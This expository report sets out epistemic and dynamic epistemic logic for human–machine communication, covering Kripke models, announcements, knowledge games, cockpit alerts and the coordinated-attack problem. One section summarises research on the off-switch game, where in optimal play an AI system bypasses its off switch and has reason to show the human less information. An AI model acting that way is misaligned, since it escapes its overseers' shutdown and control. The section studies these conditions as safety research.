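# Epistemic-logic models of knowledge and communication between humans and automated systems

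## How logic represents knowledge, belief and messages

Epistemic logic deals with what agents know and believe, including about one another. An agent can be anything whose information someone wants to model. *Knowledge and Information Flow*, a chapter of the introductory logic course Logic in Action, lists measuring devices and computer processes as agents alongside human beings. The logic therefore suits cockpits and control rooms, where some agents are people and others are machines.

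Suppose an operator runs a machine with a cooling pump. The machine switches on a warning light on her panel exactly when the pump has stopped, but it has no sensor that registers where she is looking. If she is facing the panel when the light comes on, she knows that the pump has stopped. If she has turned to another screen, she sees the same things whether or not the pump has stopped, so she does not know. In both cases, the machine has the information that the pump has stopped but no information about whether she saw the light. Ordinary English can describe this situation, but it starts to fail with questions one level up, such as whether she knows that the machine cannot detect that she saw the light. The answers to such questions can determine whether a second alarm is worth sounding.

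### Possible worlds

A possible world is a way things might be, as far as some agent can tell, described by all the facts the modeller has chosen to include. The two facts here are whether the pump has stopped, written p, and whether the operator is looking at the panel. They give four possible worlds: stopped/looking, stopped/away, running/looking and running/away.

Each agent also has an accessibility relation, a set of ordered pairs of worlds. The operator's relation contains the pair (w, v) if her information in w is compatible with v. She sees a lit panel in stopped/looking and a dark one in running/looking, so in each of these worlds her information is compatible only with that world. When her back is turned, she cannot tell a stopped pump from a running one, so her relation connects stopped/away with running/away in both directions. The machine registers whether the pump is running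 but not whether she is looking, so its relation connects stopped/looking with stopped/away, and running/looking with running/away. For both agents, every world is accessible from itself.

The worlds, the relations and a valuation (a list of which basic facts hold in which world) make up a Kripke model, which takes its name from the logician Saul Kripke. A formula is true or false at a world of such a model. A basic fact is true at w if the valuation lists it there, "not φ" is true at w if φ is false there, and "φ and ψ" is true at w if both parts are. For knowledge, with Kᵢ φ short for "agent i knows that φ", the rule is:

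Kᵢ φ is true at w exactly when φ is true at every world that is accessible for i from w.

Belief follows the same rule as knowledge but uses a second relation. Bᵢ φ is true at w exactly when φ is true at every world that agent i considers plausible at w. An agent can believe something false because the belief relation, unlike the knowledge relation, may leave out the actual world.

Let o stand for the operator and m for the machine. At stopped/looking, Kₒ p is true, and so is Kₘ p, because the pump has stopped in both worlds that the machine's information leaves open. But Kₘ Kₒ p, "the machine knows that the operator knows that p", is false, because one of those two worlds is stopped/away, where she does not know that p. The operator's information leaves only the actual world open, so Kₒ ¬Kₘ Kₒ p is true, which answers the question posed in English.

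That calculation used worlds that the operator herself had ruled out. At stopped/looking, she knows that she has not turned away, but the model still needs stopped/away, because the machine cannot exclude it, and running/away, because an operator with her back turned could not exclude it. *A Model for Knowledge*, a chapter of the textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995) by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, makes the same point with a deck of three cards. The chapter also makes clear that this notion of knowledge is minimal. An agent knows φ when φ follows from the agent's information, so a machine can know things in this sense without having a mind.

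The possible-worlds reading of "know" and "believe" goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), which *Epistemic Logic* (Rendsvig and Symons 2019) calls the foundational text of the field. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses were among the computer scientists who adopted the logic in the 1980s and gave one of the first epistemic-logic treatments of common knowledge, defined below. Jan Plaza added public announcements in 1989. In 1998, Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki introduced a general method for events that different agents perceive differently. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* describes their method as the dominant approach to dynamic epistemic logic (DEL), which extends epistemic logic with operators for events that change what agents know.

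### The axioms and their price

Four principles come up again and again in this literature. Each corresponds to a condition on the accessibility relation.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols | Condition on the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, truth | What an agent knows is true | Kφ → φ | Every world is accessible from itself |
| 4, positive introspection | An agent who knows φ knows that she knows it | Kφ → KKφ | If v is accessible from w, and u from v, then u is accessible from w |
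| 5, negative introspection | An agent who does not know φ knows that she does not know it | ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ | If v and u are both accessible from w, then u is accessible from v |
| D, consistency | An agent who believes φ does not also believe its negation | Bφ → ¬B¬φ | From every world, at least one world is accessible |

Axioms 4 and 5 also apply to belief, with B in place of K, but T does not, since beliefs can be false. The usual system for knowledge, S5, combines T with 4 and 5, and the usual system for belief, KD45, combines D with 4 and 5. Together, the S5 conditions make the relation an equivalence relation, which divides the worlds into groups whose members the agent cannot tell apart.

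Axiom 5 is the controversial one. Suppose the panel now has a text display that occasionally freezes on its last value, and it reads "pump running". The operator has the same information whether the display is live and the pump is running or the display has frozen and the pump has stopped. Her relation connects these two worlds, so in neither of them does she know that the pump is running. This is already a strict standard, since it denies her knowledge even when the display is working. By axiom 5, she also knows that she does not know. An operator who has never seen the display freeze would not know this. She would presumably say that she knows the pump is running, and she would sometimes be wrong.

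An agent can never wrongly believe that she knows something if she satisfies axiom 5, axiom D and the principle that whatever an agent knows, she also believes, a result that Rendsvig and Symons credit to Frans Voorbraak (1993). Suppose that she believes that she knows the pump is running, although she does not know it. By axiom 5, she knows that she does not know it, so by the third principle she also believes that she does not know it. She then believes a statement and its negation, which D forbids. If we add a fourth principle, that an agent who believes φ believes that she knows φ, belief implies knowledge and the two notions collapse into one. Giving up any one of the four principles prevents the collapse.

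In mode confusion, an operator is mistaken about the automation's current mode, and often convinced of knowing it. This report therefore later introduces a separate logic for pilots' failures of negative introspection. Hintikka himself rejected axiom 5, the axiom of negative introspection. On his account, a situation in which the agent has learned more is an alternative to her present one, but her present situation is not an alternative to the better-informed one, so the relation is not symmetric. Defenders of the axiom mostly work in computer science and game theory, and want to model agents that have a complete overview of their own information. This idealisation may be nearly harmless for a flight computer. Timothy Williamson criticises positive introspection too, arguing that it fails for knowledge based on slightly inexact observation, such as reading a needle by eye.

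Some idealisation remains whichever axioms the modeller drops. Under any choice of relation, an agent who knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ also knows ψ, because ψ is true in every world where both of those are true. An agent also knows every formula that is true throughout the model. She is therefore logically omniscient, meaning that she knows every logical consequence of what she knows. If two readings on the panel together imply that the pump is about to overheat, she counts as knowing this, even if working it out would take her an hour. Hintikka pointed out in 1962 that a person may fail to see that one statement entails another. He and others later tried to solve this problem with "impossible" worlds, in which the laws of logic fail and which an agent may mistakenly consider possible. An analysis of the Therac-25 radiotherapy overdoses takes a more practical approach and uses bounded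 knowledge, which covers only what an operator concludes from the display in a single, fixed round of inferences.

### Runs and local states

Computer scientists can draw the worlds and connections by hand for a panel with one light. For a system that runs for hours and exchanges thousands of signals, they build the model from the system's possible histories.

At any moment each agent has a local state: all the information it has at that moment, such as what the display shows or what the controller's memory contains. A global state is a list (sₑ, s₁, …, sₙ) made up of the state of the environment and the local state of each of the n agents. A run r assigns a global state to every time 0, 1, 2 and so on, so it is one complete history, and a system is a set of runs. A run together with a time, (r, m), is a point, and the points serve as the possible worlds. With rᵢ(m) for agent i's local state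 at that point, the definition of indistinguishability is a single equation:

(r, m) and (r′, m′) are indistinguishable to agent i exactly when rᵢ(m) = r′ᵢ(m′).

Agent i knows φ at a point when φ is true at every point that i cannot distinguish from it. Two points are indistinguishable to i when i has the same local state at both. This is an equivalence relation, so knowledge satisfies axioms T, 4 and 5. *A Model for Knowledge* notes that this happens whenever the worlds an agent considers possible depend only on its information.

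This construction defines what an agent "considers possible", but the modeller still has to make two decisions. One is what to include in the local state. This affects what the agent knows about the past, because the two times in the equation may differ. Suppose the warning light flashes at ten o'clock and goes out again. If the operator's local state at five past ten is only the dark panel in front of her, it equals her local state at many moments of an uneventful shift, so she does not know that anything happened. If her local state also includes her memory of the flash, she does know.

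The other decision is which runs to include in the system. If the machine sends the operator a message over a channel that either delivers it at once or loses it for good, the machine has the same local state after sending in both kinds of run. It therefore does not know that the message arrived, and can only resend it until an acknowledgement comes back. If engineers install a channel that always delivers at once, the system no longer includes runs in which the message is lost, so the machine knows that the message has arrived as soon as it sends it, without an acknowledgement. If delivery always takes exactly five rounds, a machine that counts the rounds knows after the fifth. The machine's memory can be the same with the unreliable channel and the perfect one, but its knowledge differs because what an agent knows depends on the whole system. An engineer who models the channel incorrectly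 will therefore also be wrong about what the machine knows.

### What a group knows

Statements such as Kₘ Kₒ p are nested knowledge, knowledge about someone's knowledge. For a whole group there are two further notions.

Distributed knowledge is what the members of a group would know if they pooled their information. A world is possible for the group only if it is possible for every member. When the actual world is stopped/away, the operator cannot exclude running/away, but she knows that she has turned away. The machine cannot exclude stopped/looking, but it knows that the pump has stopped. Together they can exclude every world but the actual one, so they have distributed knowledge that the pump has stopped and nobody is watching, although neither knows this alone.

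A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. *A Model for Knowledge* proves that p is common knowledge at w exactly when p is true at every world reachable from w by any number of steps, where each step may follow any member's relation. This test is easier to apply than the definition. For example, let p be the fact that the pump has stopped. Both parties know p at stopped/looking. But one step along the machine's relation leads to stopped/away, and a further step along the operator's relation leads to running/away, where p is false, so p is not common knowledge at stopped/looking.

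By the same test, anything true in every world of the model is common knowledge there. The four-world model has no world in which the bulb has burnt out, so it is common knowledge in that model that the bulb works. The operator and the machine both know it, both know that they both know it, and so on. No agent in a model can even suspect a failure that the modeller has left out. *A Model for Knowledge* remarks on this for a puzzle about children in which no child is blind. If one child might be blind, the description of the worlds has to include that possibility.

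### Announcements

The simplest event in DEL is the public announcement, in which everyone hears and accepts a true statement, and it is common knowledge that they do. The announcement deletes every world in which the statement was false and leaves the relations among the remaining worlds unchanged. The formula [φ!]ψ means "after the announcement of φ, ψ is true".

If the machine sounds a horn that nobody in the building can miss, and everyone is certain of that, the two worlds where the pump is running disappear. Stopped/looking and stopped/away remain, and p is true at both, so it is now common knowledge that the pump has stopped. The machine still cannot tell whether the operator is looking, but it no longer needs that information to know that the operator knows p.

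An announcement can change what agents know even when all of them already knew its content. The standard example is the muddy children puzzle. Two of three children have muddy foreheads, and each child sees the others' foreheads but not her own. Their father says that at least one forehead is muddy, which all three can already see. Before he speaks, each muddy child considers it possible that her own forehead is clean. If it were, the other muddy child would see two clean foreheads and could not rule out that nobody is muddy. So each muddy child considers it possible that the other considers it possible that nobody is muddy. The father's remark rules out the world in which nobody is muddy, and with it that possibility. He then asks whether anyone knows the state of her own forehead, and all three say no. Each muddy child can now infer that she is muddy, because otherwise the other would have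 said yes. When the father asks again, both say yes. Without his opening remark, all three would have kept answering no, however often he asked.

Announcing some true statements makes them false. "The pump has stopped and you do not know it" may be true when a colleague says it to the operator, but it is false once the operator has heard it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) discusses such cases as Moore sentences. DEL therefore computes the new model after an announcement and evaluates the formula again, rather than simply adding the formula to what everyone knows.

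### Event models and a message that may be lost

Most messages between people and machines are less public than a horn. Baltag, Moss and Solecki's idea was to describe an event in the same way as a situation, with alternatives that some agents cannot tell apart. An event model consists of a set of events that may have occurred, an accessibility relation on those events for each agent, and a precondition for each event, a formula that must be true for the event to occur. Product update then combines a model of what agents know with an event model:

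- The new worlds are all pairs (w, e) in which w is an old world and the precondition of e is true at w.
- For agent i, (v, f) is accessible from (w, e) exactly when v was accessible from w and f is accessible from e.
- The basic facts at (w, e) are those at w, since a message changes information and leaves the pump alone.

The second rule combines any uncertainty an agent has about what the situation was with any uncertainty about what has just happened. The event model contains nothing about what the agents knew beforehand. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as a strength, because the same event model gives the right result in different starting situations.

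The lost-message example starts with two worlds, stopped and running. The machine can tell them apart, but the operator, who is in another room, cannot. The machine sends her the message "the pump has stopped" if it knows that p, and sends nothing otherwise. The channel may lose the message. Both parties know all this.

There are three possible events. In *delivered*, the machine sends the message and it arrives. In *lost*, the machine sends it and it does not arrive. Both have the precondition Kₘ p. In *silence*, the machine sends nothing, and the precondition is ¬Kₘ p. The machine can tell *silence* from the other two because it has a record of what it sent, but it cannot tell *delivered* from *lost*. The operator can tell *delivered* from the other two, but she cannot tell *lost* from *silence* because nothing arrives in either case.

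Two worlds and three events give six pairs, and the preconditions rule out three. The stopped world satisfies Kₘ p, so it combines with delivered and with lost. The running world combines only with silence. Three worlds are left, and the second rule fixes what each agent can tell apart:

| World after the update | Left open by the operator's information | Left open by the machine's information |
|---|---|---|
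| (stopped, delivered) | only this world | this world and (stopped, lost) |
| (stopped, lost) | this world and (running, silence) | this world and (stopped, delivered) |
| (running, silence) | this world and (stopped, lost) | only this world |

Suppose the message arrives, so the actual world is (stopped, delivered). The operator knows that the pump has stopped (Kₒ p), and so does the machine. But the machine's information leaves (stopped, lost) open, and in that world the operator does not know that the pump has stopped. The machine therefore does not know that the operator knows (Kₘ Kₒ p is false), and the operator knows that it does not. The proposition p is also not common knowledge, because one step for the machine followed by one for the operator leads to a world where the pump is running.

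If the message does not arrive, the same three worlds remain, but the actual one is (stopped, lost). The operator does not know whether the pump has stopped, and the machine still cannot tell whether she knows. *Knowledge and Information Flow* gives a similar everyday example, in which one student has heard the teacher say that p but cannot tell whether the student beside her was paying attention.

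An acknowledgement adds one layer of knowledge. If the operator confirms receipt and her confirmation arrives, the machine knows that she knows the message's content. She does not know that the machine knows this, because her confirmation might have been lost. Sietsma (2012), in *Logics of Communication and Knowledge*, contrasts this with a telephone call, in which both speakers are sure that they hear each other and the content becomes common knowledge at once. Over a channel that may lose messages, no number of confirmations can make the content common knowledge. This is the central difficulty in the coordinated attack problem, which the proofs about unreliable messages address.

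The careful operator described so far treats an empty inbox as compatible with a lost message. A less careful operator takes no news to mean that all is well. We can model her by replacing the knowledge relation with a belief relation under which, when *lost* occurs, she considers only *silence* possible. If she started out unsure whether the pump was running, then at (stopped, lost) product update leaves (running, silence) as the only world she considers possible, so she falsely believes that the pump is running. Her event model differs from the careful operator's by a single arrow, but it gives her a false belief where the careful operator merely lacked information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same kind of arrow for private announcements, where one agent receives a secret message and the others mistakenly believe that nothing has happened.

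Product update can make an agent's beliefs inconsistent, a problem that does not arise for knowledge. Suppose the careless operator already believed, correctly, that the pump had stopped, and then hears nothing. The only world she considers possible is the one where the pump has stopped, and the only event she considers possible is *silence*, which cannot occur in that world. Product update therefore leaves her no accessible world. Every formula is then true "at every world she takes seriously", so she believes everything, contradictions included, and axiom D has failed. In *Dynamic Epistemic Logics*, van Eijck explains that the conditions behind T, 4 and 5 survive product update, because T requires a loop at every world, while 4 and 5 require certain arrows only when certain others are present. The condition behind D requires at least one arrow from every world, and an update can remove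 the last one. A person in her place would presumably revise one of the two beliefs. Product update has no rule for choosing which, and van Eijck gives the defect as one reason logicians went on to combine it with theories of belief revision.

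## Games in which the players know different things

Product update computes what every agent knows after a given message, but not which message an agent would choose to send. To predict that, a model must also include what the agents want, which game theory represents with payoffs. A game consists of players, each player's available strategies, and a payoff for each player that depends on what all of them do. If the players have different information, a move may give the others evidence about what the mover knows.

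### Knowledge games

In the board game Cluedo, three cards lying face down on the table name a murderer, a weapon and a room. Six players hold the other eighteen cards and try to work out what the three are. In his doctoral thesis, *Knowledge Games*, van Ditmarsch (2000) called all games of this kind "knowledge games". In these games, a dealer distributes a finite number of cards, the players see only their own, no card changes hands, and only the players' knowledge changes during play.

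The deal determines the first Kripke model. Its worlds are all the deals that give each player the number of cards she actually has. A player cannot tell two deals apart if and only if she holds the same cards in both, so her hand is her local state. In the simplest useful case, three players each hold one of three cards, which are red, white and blue. There are six possible deals. Suppose the actual deal is rwb, in which player 1 has red, player 2 white and player 3 blue. Player 1 cannot tell it from rbw, player 2 cannot tell it from bwr, and player 3 cannot tell it from wrb.

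A move combines a question with its answer. The article *Knowledge Games* (van Ditmarsch, 2001) represents a move as a set of possible answers, some of which certain players cannot tell apart. This is effectively an event model, though the article does not use that term, and the next state of the game comes from the same kind of product as in product update.

*The description of game actions in Cluedo* (van Ditmarsch, 2001) works through the three-card case. Suppose player 1 shows her red card to player 2, while player 3 sees that player 1 is showing a card but not which one. All six deals remain in the model, because player 1 could have shown a card in any of them. Player 2 now knows the whole deal. Player 3 does not know the deal, but she knows that player 2 does.

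Suppose instead that player 1 says aloud that she does not have the white card. This public announcement eliminates the two deals in which she has it. Player 3, who holds blue, now knows the deal. Player 2, who holds white, does not, because she cannot tell whether player 1 has red or blue. If player 2 then ends her turn without claiming to have won, she reveals that she does not know the deal. She would have known it if she held red or blue, so player 1 can infer that she holds white and work out the rest. This inference requires that player 2 reasons perfectly and would claim a win if she could.

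Cluedo players may ask about cards they hold, so a question by itself reveals nothing about the asker's hand, but her next move can. Suppose a player asks for Scarlett, the knife and the kitchen, and nobody can show her any of these cards. If she held none of them, they would have to be the three on the table, and she would make her accusation and win. If she ends her turn instead, everyone knows that she holds at least one of them.

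Outside such games, people mostly ask because they want to know. Ågotnes, van Benthem and colleagues, in *Question–Answer Games*, give the example of a visitor lost in Manhattan who asks a stranger whether the station is to the right. For agent 1 to ask agent 2 "p?" sincerely, two conditions must hold:

- ¬K₁ p ∧ ¬K₁ ¬p: the asker does not know whether p.
- ¬K₁ ¬(K₂ p ∨ K₂ ¬p): as far as the asker knows, the other agent may know whether p.

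If a modeller makes not knowing the answer a precondition of asking a question, product update deletes every world in which the asker knows the answer, and everyone who hears the question learns that the asker did not know it. A captain who asks her first officer "Are we still in normal mode?" therefore reveals that she is unsure. If she reads the same words from a checklist, she does not reveal whether she is unsure, since crews go through checklists whether or not anyone is in doubt. The modeller therefore has to know which convention a question follows, as well as its wording.

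Van Ditmarsch could describe every state and move of Cluedo in logic, but not how to play it well. He left open which of two questions a player should prefer, since that depends on what each possible answer would let the next player ask. Logicians still use the game as a test case. *A process algebraic framework for multi-agent dynamic epistemic systems* (2024) models a version with three players and eight cards because it already includes strategic thinking, private and public communication, and the transfer of knowledge.

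Van Ditmarsch observes that Cluedo players always have common knowledge of the model itself. Operators of real systems may lack this knowledge; a pilot, for example, may be unaware that the aircraft has a certain mode.

### Crew and computer as players

Van Ditmarsch describes knowledge games as competitive games that players either win or lose. Ahrenbach (2017), in *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer*, argues that they need not be competitive. In his view, a game requires only that the players' payoffs depend on one another's actions, and a knowledge game requires only that the players also have different information. A pilot, a first officer and a flight computer meet both conditions. Their shared goal is an accurate picture of the situation and control inputs that suit it, and whether they achieve it depends on how they pass information to one another.

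Ågotnes and colleagues do not count the stranger in Manhattan as a player, because he answers the question but has no interest in the outcome. A flight computer has no interest in the outcome either, but its designers can give it an objective, such as keeping the aircraft out of a stall, and that is enough to define its payoffs mathematically.

The moves in Ahrenbach's cockpit include control inputs as well as words. When a pilot pulls the nose up, he argues, her input conveys that she believes the aircraft is in a state where this is safe. The first officer can infer this belief, and so can a flight computer whose only evidence of her thoughts is the position of the controls. The inference depends on an axiom of his pilot logic that a pilot takes an action only if she believes it is safe. The axiom does not account for accidental inputs or for pilots who knowingly take risks.

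Despite this game-theoretic motivation, Ahrenbach's logic contains no payoff function. It has operators for knowledge, belief, the results of an action and the results of doing the action safely. Each action has the usual precondition and a second one that must hold for the action to be safe. The logic therefore only sorts actions into safe and unsafe. This is enough to detect an unsafe input and to ask what the pilot must have failed to know. But the logic cannot rank the available actions in an emergency where all of them are unsafe. It also provides no way to weigh a 10% risk or to decide whether a warning is worth the distraction.

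### Choosing what to announce

In *What will they say?*, Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch (2011) add payoffs while keeping the events as simple as possible. In their public announcement games, each agent i has a goal γᵢ, a formula, usually about what somebody knows, that she wants to be true after everyone has spoken. Her strategies at the actual world are the announcements φᵢ that she knows to be true. All the agents speak at once, which has the same effect as one public announcement of K₁φ₁ ∧ … ∧ Kₙφₙ. Agent i's payoff is 1 if γᵢ is true afterwards and 0 otherwise.

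In their first example, Ann knows whether a is true and Bill knows whether b is true. Both facts are in fact true, and it is common knowledge that at least one of them is. Ann does not want Bill to learn whether a is true unless she learns whether b is, and Bill has the corresponding goal. Each can either announce a fact or say nothing informative. Ann's payoff comes first:

| | Bill says nothing | Bill announces b |
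|---|---|---|
| Ann says nothing | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Ann announces a | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The matrix has two Nash equilibria, one in which both players speak and one in which both keep quiet. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

But neither player knows that this is the matrix. Ann considers it possible that b is false. In that world, Bill knows that a is true, since at least one of the facts must be, and he cannot truthfully announce b. Likewise, Bill considers it possible that a is false, in which case Ann could not truthfully announce a. Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch prove more generally that a Nash equilibrium can be common knowledge only if every announcement in it is uninformative. The proof is short. For an equilibrium to be common knowledge, the same announcements must be available in every world of the model, and an informative announcement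 is one that its speaker could not truthfully make in some world.

They solve this by defining a strategy as a complete plan of what the agent will say for each thing she might turn out to know, and by averaging the payoffs over all the worlds. This makes the whole model a single game, equivalent to a Bayesian game. In one equilibrium of Ann and Bill's version, both say nothing regardless of what they know, and each gets an average payoff of 2/3. In another, both reveal everything, and each gets a payoff of 1. The theory does not determine which equilibrium two strangers would reach.

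Choosing what to announce is easier when an agent's goal is positive. A positive goal is built from facts, their negations, "and", "or", knowledge and announcements, and does not require anyone to remain ignorant. An example is "the pilot knows whether the mode is protected". Announcements can only delete worlds, and deleting worlds cannot make a true positive goal false. So an agent with a positive goal can never do worse by announcing everything she knows, whatever the others say, and she knows this even if she does not know which world is actual.

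The theorem therefore implies that a flight computer whose only goal is for the pilot to know the mode should announce everything. No cockpit designer would do this, but it follows from the assumptions that announcements carry no penalty, that everyone hears them and that everyone instantly draws every consequence. The theorem also covers only a single round of simultaneous announcements. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic Games with Epistemic Temporal Goals* (2020) proves that when agents take turns making public announcements, finding a joint strategy for a team is PSPACE-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

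### What an alert is worth

A small invented example shows what changes once messages have a price and can go unnoticed. An aircraft has a protected mode, in which the flight computer prevents a stall whatever the pilot does, and an unprotected mode, in which it does not. Pulling up is worth 2 in the protected mode and −10 in the unprotected one. Holding the present attitude is worth 0 in both. The pilot gives the protected mode a probability of 90%, which is also how often it is in force, and she and the computer share the payoff. Without further information, pulling up is worth

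0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−10) = 0.8,

which is better than 0, so she pulls up.

Ahrenbach's logic infers beliefs from actions but leaves out payoffs, which affect how much an action reveals. With the payoffs in this game, pulling up is the better choice whenever the pilot gives the protected mode a probability above 5/6, or about 83%. A computer that registers her input can conclude only that her confidence exceeds this threshold, and she may know that she is taking a chance. If pulling up in the unprotected mode were worth −100, the threshold would be about 98%, and the same input would be much stronger evidence that she believes the protected mode is active.

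Now let the computer sound an alert in the unprotected mode only, at a cost of 1 for the interruption. If the pilot always notices it, she holds when she hears it and pulls up when she does not. The expected value rises to

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (0 − 1) = 1.7.

She benefits from the alert even on flights when it stays silent, because silence now tells her that the mode is protected.

Suppose she misses the alert with probability m. When she misses it, she pulls up in the unprotected mode and the cost of the alert comes on top, so the expected value is

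0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−10m − 1) = 1.7 − m.

This is more than 0.8 only if m is less than 0.9, so alerting is better than silence only if the pilot misses fewer than 90% of the alerts. This threshold comes from comparing the penalty of 1 for sending an alert with the loss of 10 that the alert prevents when she notices it. It is unrelated to her 90% confidence in the protected mode. If an alert prevented a loss of only 2, she would have to notice it more than half the time for alerting to be better.

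Even a poor alert is therefore better than none by this measure, but it can also mislead the pilot. If she knows she misses half of all alerts, hearing nothing should raise her confidence that the aircraft is in the protected mode from 90% to about 95%. When she misses an alert, she then pulls up with more confidence than she would have had with no alert on the aircraft.

The designers could instead signal the protected mode, so that silence means danger. A missed signal would then only make the pilot hold when she could have pulled up. But each signal would still lower the payoff by 1, and the computer would now interrupt her on 90% of flights. Even if she never missed a signal, the expected value would be only 0.9.

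In all of these cases, the computer does not need to know whether the pilot noticed the alert, because only she has to act on it. But in the electronic mail game, two players have to act together, and even a message that almost always arrives may not be enough for them to do so.

### An AI system that may bypass its off switch

In the alert example, the machine has information and the human acts. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which the machine can act too. The game builds on an earlier off-switch game by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in which an AI assistant is uncertain about a human's preferences and the human knows everything the assistant knows. If the human is rational, the assistant has no reason to avoid being switched off, because leaving the decision to her can only improve the result.

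Garber and colleagues give each side private information. Chance selects a state, and the human and the AI system each receive an observation that depends on it. The AI system can then carry out a proposed action at once, bypassing the off switch, shut itself down, or wait. If it waits, the human either lets the action go ahead or turns the system off. Both players receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action went ahead.

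Their main example is about deleting files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. The AI system knows whether the deletion code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the AI system always waits for the human's decision, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1, and to allow it on version 2.0, where it averages +2. The expected payoff is then 1. It rises to 7/4 if the AI system runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, while the human answers as before. No other pair of strategies does as well. So the AI system sometimes bypasses its off switch even though the human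 is rational and both want the same thing.

The gain comes from what the human can infer when the AI system waits. If the system waits only for modern code, she knows that the code is modern whenever she has to decide, whereas she learns nothing if it always waits. A player in the three-card game revealed her hand in the same way, by ending her turn. If either side could send the other its whole observation, they would avoid both negative outcomes and average 2.

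If the AI system's observation adds nothing to the human's, there is an optimal pair of strategies in which the AI system always waits. If the human's observation adds nothing to the AI system's, there is an optimal pair in which it never waits. The appendix adds a result about nested knowledge. Whenever the AI system knows that the human knows its observation, it can wait without loss, but the human's knowledge alone does not guarantee this.

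Garber and colleagues show that, between the extremes, the AI system can defer less as the human learns more. They use a variant with three equally likely versions of the operating system. Type A code is worth +1 on version 1.0, −2 on 1.1 and +3 on 2.0, while type B code is worth −5, +3 and +3 respectively. If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the pair does best when the AI system always waits, with an expected payoff of 1. If she sees the whole number, the AI system should run type A code without asking and wait only for type B, which raises the expected payoff to 4/3. She can then infer from a request that the code is type B, and refuse it only on version 1.0, where it is worth −5. If the AI system also asked about type A code, she could not make this inference, and the expected payoff would fall to 7/6.

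Making the AI system less informed can also make it wait less often. Garber and colleagues add a round of messages that don't reduce either side's payoff, sent before either side acts. They show that letting the AI system send more messages, or the human fewer, sometimes makes the AI system wait less. For any number of available messages, they construct a game in which the AI system always waits, but almost never does once one more message is available. More information or more messages never lower the best achievable payoff, but they do not reliably make the AI system defer more.

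These results show that such games exist but not how common they are, and Garber and colleagues leave open whether their examples resemble situations that arise in practice. The results also assume a single round, a shared payoff, common knowledge of the game's structure, and that giving human feedback does not itself reduce the payoff. Because the payoff is shared, an AI system that bypasses the switch in optimal play is doing what is best for the human according to the model's payoff function. This is worrying mainly if that function omits something she cares about, as Garber and colleagues think payoff functions often do.

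They relax the assumption of full rationality in one respect, by considering a human who draws no conclusion from the AI system's waiting and decides only on her own observation. Waiting can no longer inform her, yet giving her more information can still make the AI system wait less. More information can now also lower the expected payoff, and that loss never happens when both sides play optimally. In such a game, an AI system that could choose what the human sees would have a reason to show her less, even though it has the same goal as she does.

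## Proofs about unreliable messages and one-sided observation

Only the pilot has to act on an alert, but some tasks require two agents to act together and penalise an agent who acts alone. Each agent then needs to know whether the other will act, which depends on what the other knows about her. Several theorems establish how many layers of this nested knowledge a channel can produce, and under which conditions it can never produce common knowledge.

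### Coordinated attack

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, analyse a problem that the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on two hills above a valley where their enemy waits. They win if both attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no plan at first, and neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who needs an hour for the trip and may get lost or be captured, though on this night he gets through every time.

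General A sends the message "Let's attack at dawn", and B sends back a confirmation. Each delivery adds one layer of knowledge, as in the lost-message example. Once both messages have arrived, B knows the plan and A knows that B knows it, but B does not know that A knows this.

The generals might hope that some number of layers is enough. Halpern and Moses prove that none is, by induction on the number of messages delivered before the attack:

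1. If no message arrives, B has not heard of the plan, so there is no joint attack.
2. Assume that k deliveries are not enough, and suppose that k + 1 were. The general who sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so he would attack even if it had not.
3. The plan must guarantee that the generals attack together or not at all. The other general must therefore also attack without the last message, which means that k deliveries were enough after all. This contradicts the assumption.

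The only plans that rule out a lone attack are therefore those under which nobody ever attacks. This is true even if the messenger delivers every message, because the generals have to allow for the possibility that he failed to.

Halpern and Moses also explain the failure in terms of common knowledge. Suppose the generals have a plan that works. If A attacks at one point, he attacks at every point where he has the same local state, and B attacks at those points too because the plan works. So whenever both attack, A knows that both are attacking, and by the same argument so does B. Since this holds at every point of the system, they also both know that they both know it, and the argument repeats for every further layer. A joint attack must therefore be common knowledge.

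A second theorem rules this out for any channel that meets two conditions. It must always be possible that no further message will arrive, and an agent who has received nothing for a while must consider it possible that nobody else has either. On such a channel, a fact is common knowledge at a given time only if it would also have been common knowledge then with no messages delivered. For example, if everyone can see the same clock, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock, whether or not messages arrive. The attack cannot become common knowledge, because the generals would not attack without messages. Halpern and Moses also prove that, even if the attacks need not be simultaneous, no plan can guarantee that if one general attacks, the other eventually will.

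Common knowledge can also fail even when no message is ever lost. In another of their examples, a message from processor R2 to processor D2 arrives either at once or after exactly d seconds, and both processors know this. R2 sends a message at time t without stating the time in it. R2 can be sure that D2 has the message only at t + d. D2 cannot tell whether the message was fast or slow, so D2 has to wait d seconds after it arrives to be sure that R2 knows D2 has it. R2 must allow for a slow message, so R2 knows that D2 has reached this point only at t + 2d. Every further layer of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another d seconds. If d is a millisecond, the processors gain a thousand such layers in a second, but common knowledge requires infinitely many, so they never reach it.

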